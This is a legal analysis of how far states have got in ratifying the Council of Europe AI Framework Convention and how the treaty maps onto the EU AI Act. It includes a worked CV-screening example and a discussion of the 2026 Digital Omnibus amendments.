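The UK government has given no date. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked for one on 3 February 2026, and the minister replied by listing international bodies the UK works with (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). He asked again on 23 June and was told that the treaty is flexible and allows regulation sector by sector (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

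In evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, saw no significant obstacles to putting the Convention into effect but described the work required as "pretty extensive" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Asked how the UK would meet its obligations on the private sector, Narayan called the scope "still an open question". If the UK ratifies, it must cover private companies, but its preference for sector-by-sector rules suggests it would do so through "other appropriate measures".

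Switzerland signed in March 2025 and plans to change its laws before it ratifies. According to BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, the government wants to amend laws sector by sector where possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It gave the justice department until the end of 2026 to prepare draft legislation for public consultation. The Federal Office of Justice held a workshop for interested groups in October 2025, for which it wrote *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported that the government was still preparing the binding measures. Parliament will consider the legislation only after the consultation, so Switzerland looks unlikely to ratify in 2027.

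Ukraine and Japan have signed without ratifying. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Ukraine's would count towards both numbers, while Japan's would count only towards the five because it is not a member. When Ukraine signed, it declared that the Convention would not apply to its territory under Russian occupation until it regained control there.

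States already tied to EU law may offer the best chance of early entry into force. Of the 15 Council of Europe members in the table that have signed, seven are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopt much of the EU's single market law through the European Economic Area. These ten have reasons to adopt rules like the AI Act whatever happens to the treaty, so ratifying should add relatively little burden. Ratification by three of them would meet the Council of Europe condition. But the treaty would then extend mainly to countries that were already moving towards the EU's rules.

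### The United States

The Biden administration signed the Convention four months before it left office. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. The order was one of the main instruments the US could have used to apply the treaty to its own agencies. In February 2025 the US also declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, a much weaker, non-binding text. Ratifying the Convention would ordinarily require the president to seek the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which Trump is very unlikely to do after declining to sign the declaration. The US has not withdrawn its signature, so a later administration could still seek ratification.

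For the EU, this weakens the case for the compromise of March 2024. The Commission and several EU governments had accepted weaker terms on private companies to get wide membership, and the US was the most important member they hoped to attract. The US got the flexibility it wanted but is not bound by the convention because it has not ratified it. Every other country that joins can use the same flexibility, as Ukraine already has.

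The disadvantage falls mostly on people outside the EU, who cannot rely on the AI Act. Someone in a country that chooses "other appropriate measures" may get weaker protection against private AI systems because of a clause written largely to accommodate the United States. A party must address the risks from private AI within its jurisdiction wherever the company is based, so American companies are still partly covered. But the treaty does not require the US to control how its own agencies use AI or to address risks from its companies at home.

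The EU's compromise may still prove partly worthwhile. The UK, Canada and Japan, which had sided with the US, might not have signed a stricter text. If they ratify, three large economies will have joined the convention.

Tightening the terms without the US would be difficult, since any party could refuse an amendment, including one that joined because of the flexibility. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so willing countries could negotiate an additional agreement on private companies, but it would bind only the countries that joined it.

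## How the treaty fits with the AI Act

Under Article 3 of the EU Council's decision of April 2026, the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. It does not plan to pass a new law for this purpose. The AI Act is largely a law about products, so it is an imperfect fit for a treaty about people's rights.

### What each instrument regulates

The Convention places duties on the states and organisations that join it, and none directly on companies. Most of its articles require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some goal, such as effective remedies, and leave the choice of measures to that party.

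The AI Act places duties on both companies and public bodies. It mainly covers "providers", who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and "deployers", who use one for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity. Providers and deployers outside the EU must also comply if the system's output is used in the EU, according to the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

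The Act's requirements depend on risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) or systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control (Annex III). Chatbots and generators of synthetic media are subject to lighter transparency requirements, and most other systems are subject to almost none. The Convention also grades measures by the severity and probability of harm, but it has no list of high-risk uses. It covers any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

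The AI Act and the Convention both define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Both definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the European Commission calls them "fully aligned". One small difference is that the Act's definition requires a system to be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", whereas the Convention mentions autonomy only in a second sentence, as something that varies between systems. In theory, a system with no autonomy could fall under the treaty and not the Act, but it is hard to think of one that would still infer how to produce its outputs.

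The exemptions for research differ more, although the Commission treats them as equivalent. The Convention's exemption ends once a system is available for use, but the Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that used such a system on real people could fall under the treaty but not the Act, and the EU would have to rely on data protection law instead.

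### What "exclusively" means

The word "exclusively" follows from the EU's claim to sole competence. The AI Act generally harmonises national rules in full, so separate national laws to implement the Convention could bring back the differences that the Act removed. Article 3 of the Decision rules out such laws. National law is still needed, because EU equality directives take effect through national legislation and people enforce most of their EU rights in national courts. Article 2(11) of the AI Act also lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

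The Decision is an internal EU act, so it cannot reduce the EU's obligations to the other parties. If EU law did not cover an obligation under the treaty, the EU would need to change that law to comply.

The EU also relies on the AI Act to apply the treaty to private companies. In its declaration under Article 3(1)(b), it chose the stricter of the two options and undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to them "through the implementation of" the Act. It added that other EU law may contribute. The declaration could commit the EU to everything in those chapters, using the Act to deliver it, or only to what the Act contains. The first reading is better because Article 3(1)(b) offers no option to apply the chapters in part.

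The declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them. That is narrower than the treaty's "activities within the lifecycle", which include design. A second declaration limits the Convention to the territories where the EU treaties apply.

### Where the provisions match

The Commission considers that the AI Act covers the Convention's obligations "to a large extent", which was enough to support the EU's exclusive competence. To carry out the treaty, the EU must also meet the obligations the Act doesn't cover. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers much of this remainder.

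| Convention | Main EU provisions | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8: transparency and oversight | AI Act, Articles 13, 14, 26 and 50 | Close for high-risk systems, partial for others |
| Articles 14 and 15: remedies and procedural safeguards | AI Act, Articles 26(11), 50(1), 85 and 86; GDPR, Articles 15, 22 and 77–82 | Close on information, looser on remedies |
| Article 16(1)–(3): risk and impact management | AI Act, Articles 9, 27 and 72; GDPR, Article 35 | Close for providers of high-risk systems, uneven for deployers |
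| Article 16(4): bans or moratoria | AI Act, Articles 5 and 112 | EU law goes further |
| Article 13: safe innovation | AI Act, Articles 57–60a | EU law goes further |

The Convention only requires parties to assess whether they need any bans, while the AI Act contains bans and requires the Commission to review the list regularly. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Convention also calls on parties to enable supervised testing "as appropriate", while the Act requires every member state to have a regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others.

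The Act is weaker on remedies. Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a ruling or compensation. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation, but not a new decision, when a high-risk system listed in Annex III contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The Convention is also limited here, since Article 14 requires remedies only where a party's other international obligations already do.

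The other laws listed in the EU Council's Decision fill some of the gaps. One equality directive covers racial and ethnic origin, and another covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the rules on political advertising help meet the Convention's duty to protect democratic processes. Product liability law provides compensation for injury and property damage but does little for victims of discrimination.

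Article 26 of the Convention requires independent and impartial oversight bodies. National authorities do most of the supervision under the Act, but the 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose providers also built the underlying general-purpose model. As the EU's representative, the Commission reports to the other parties to the Convention on a system of supervision that it partly runs, so they could reasonably ask how independent it is.

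### Example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a private logistics company buys a tool that ranks job applications, and its recruiters read only the top fifty. An older applicant gets a low score and is rejected. Assume that the tool is new and that the Act's high-risk rules fully apply, which they will not until December 2027.

An AI recruitment tool is high-risk under the AI Act because recruitment is on the Annex III list. Its provider must run a risk management process, examine the training data for bias, test the tool, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties meet most of the requirements in Articles 8 and 16 of the Convention. The provider checks its own compliance, because among Annex III systems only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. In 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for independent assessments, but the Convention does not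 require them.

The employer must assign competent staff to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using the tool, and tell people when it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. The applicant is not yet a worker, so she depends on the duty to tell people about such decisions. She can then demand an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, which is close to what Article 14 of the Convention requires.

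To contest the rejection, she needs other laws. If no recruiter looked at her application, she can argue that the tool alone made the decision, in which case the GDPR would normally entitle her to human review and a chance to challenge the result. If a recruiter did consider it, her best option is the directive on equality at work. Once she presents facts that suggest age discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The explanation she obtained under the AI Act could help her find those facts.

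The match is loosest on impact assessment. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify who is likely to be affected and how, describe the human oversight, plan for what happens if harm occurs and notify the authority of the results. The European Commission's *Article 27* page, part of its online guide to the Act, shows that this duty covers only:

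- public bodies
- private entities that provide public services
- deployers of certain credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems.

The logistics company is none of these, so it does not have to carry out the assessment. A private hospital that used the same tool to hire nurses would probably have to, because the duty depends on what kind of organisation the deployer is. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists healthcare, education, social services and housing among its examples of public services.

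This does not in itself breach the Convention, which requires parties to have measures for assessing risks but does not specify who must assess them. The provider's risk management covers some of the risks, but a provider knows little about how a particular employer will use its tool. The GDPR covers more of them. The logistics company would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, because it evaluates people automatically and bases significant decisions on the results. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned, much as under Article 16 of the Convention. But it does not have to send the assessment to an authority unless a high risk remains.

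Uses outside Annex III are a bigger problem. A landlord might use a similar tool to rank prospective tenants by how much trouble they are likely to cause. Unless the tool assesses creditworthiness, Annex III probably does not cover it, and almost none of the duties above apply. The GDPR still applies. EU equality law forbids racial discrimination in housing, but its rules on age and disability cover only work. A disabled tenant would have to rely on national equality law, although the EU has committed to implementing the Convention exclusively through EU law.

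The Commission could reply that Article 10 of the Convention adds no new prohibition, because it refers to the prohibition of discrimination as it exists in international and domestic law. That is probably right, but Article 16 also requires parties to identify and reduce risks. If Stoyanova is correct that parties have a positive obligation to protect people from private AI systems, the EU cannot meet it just by showing that Annex III does not list a system. The Commission's case is convincing for the uses listed in Annex III but much less so for other uses.

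### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had expected to agree in late April but disagreed over the regulated products in Annex I. They later reached a compromise, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the EU Council on 29 June. The law took effect in late July, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

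The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the duties that matter most for the Convention:

- For Annex III systems such as the CV-screening tool, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- For systems in Annex I products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.
- Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, a year longer than before.

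The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

The right to an explanation is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who invoked the right today would probably fail.

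Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a provider puts a CV-screening tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it unless its design changes significantly. The provider can even keep selling new copies of the same model. This exemption has no end date for private employers. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption existed before the omnibus, but the later start date allows more systems to qualify.

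None of this breaches the Convention now, because the treaty is not in force. If it entered into force in the spring of 2027, the EU would have to apply it for several months without the high-risk rules that its declaration mainly relies on. The EU could point to the GDPR and equality law, but those laws do not require a provider to test a tool or design it for human oversight. The exemption for older public-sector systems is more troubling, because the Convention's strictest duties concern public authorities and it has no comparable exemption for systems already in use.

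Some of the other changes are clearly compatible with the treaty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must only take measures to support that understanding. Under the Convention, parties need only "encourage and promote" digital literacy. Employers and other deployers may now process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This could help them meet the Convention's equality duties, but the amendments do not require them to look for bias.

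The European Parliament's announcement *AI Act* (2026) says the amendments keep the Act's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo partly agrees but considers keeping them a failure. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, most of the substance that the EU needs for the Convention has survived, but there is still pressure to cut it.

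### Article 27 and the treaty's rank in EU law

Article 27(2) of the Convention is the disconnection clause the Commission had sought since 2022. Parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with one another, provided they respect the Convention's object and purpose and apply it fully in their relations with other parties. The clause will have little effect unless the EU later authorises its members to join alongside it. The clause also covers other parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules", which could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein once they adopt the AI Act through the European Economic Area.

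The EU Court of Justice ranks international agreements that bind the EU under Article 216(2) TFEU below the founding treaties but above ordinary legislation, including the AI Act. Once the Convention is in force, courts will therefore have to interpret the Act in line with it as far as the Act's wording allows.

### Could the Convention stop the EU from weakening the Act?

The treaty could arguably limit how far the EU can weaken the AI Act. It ranks above EU regulations, so Parliament and the EU Council cannot override it by passing one. If they repealed the Act's right to an explanation, for example, the EU would have to show that some other law still gave people enough information to contest a decision. It would also have to defend the change in its reports to the other parties.

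The EU has changed its law under similar pressure before. In 2017 the compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information and access to justice, found that the EU gave the public too few ways to challenge its decisions. The EU amended its rules in 2021. But the AI Convention has no compliance committee, and its Conference of the Parties can only make recommendations.

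A challenge in court would be difficult. The Court of Justice will annul EU legislation for breaching an international agreement only if the agreement's relevant provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise. In *Z* (2014), it refused to test the directive on equality at work against the UN disability convention because that treaty's provisions did not meet this standard. The Framework Convention's duties to take measures "as appropriate" are unlikely to meet it either.

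The Convention lets parties protect people more than it requires, but doesn't oblige them to keep the extra protection. Parliament and the EU Council could therefore cut the AI Act back wherever it exceeds the treaty. For private companies, the EU could reduce protection further by amending its declaration to switch to "other appropriate measures". It could also leave the Convention with about three months' notice.

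The treaty would probably make it hard for the EU to abolish a protection without replacing it, especially where public authorities use AI. It would do much less to prevent delays and exemptions like those in the omnibus. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is a stronger safeguard, because it ranks above both the Convention and the AI Act, and the Court of Justice has used it to strike down EU legislation.
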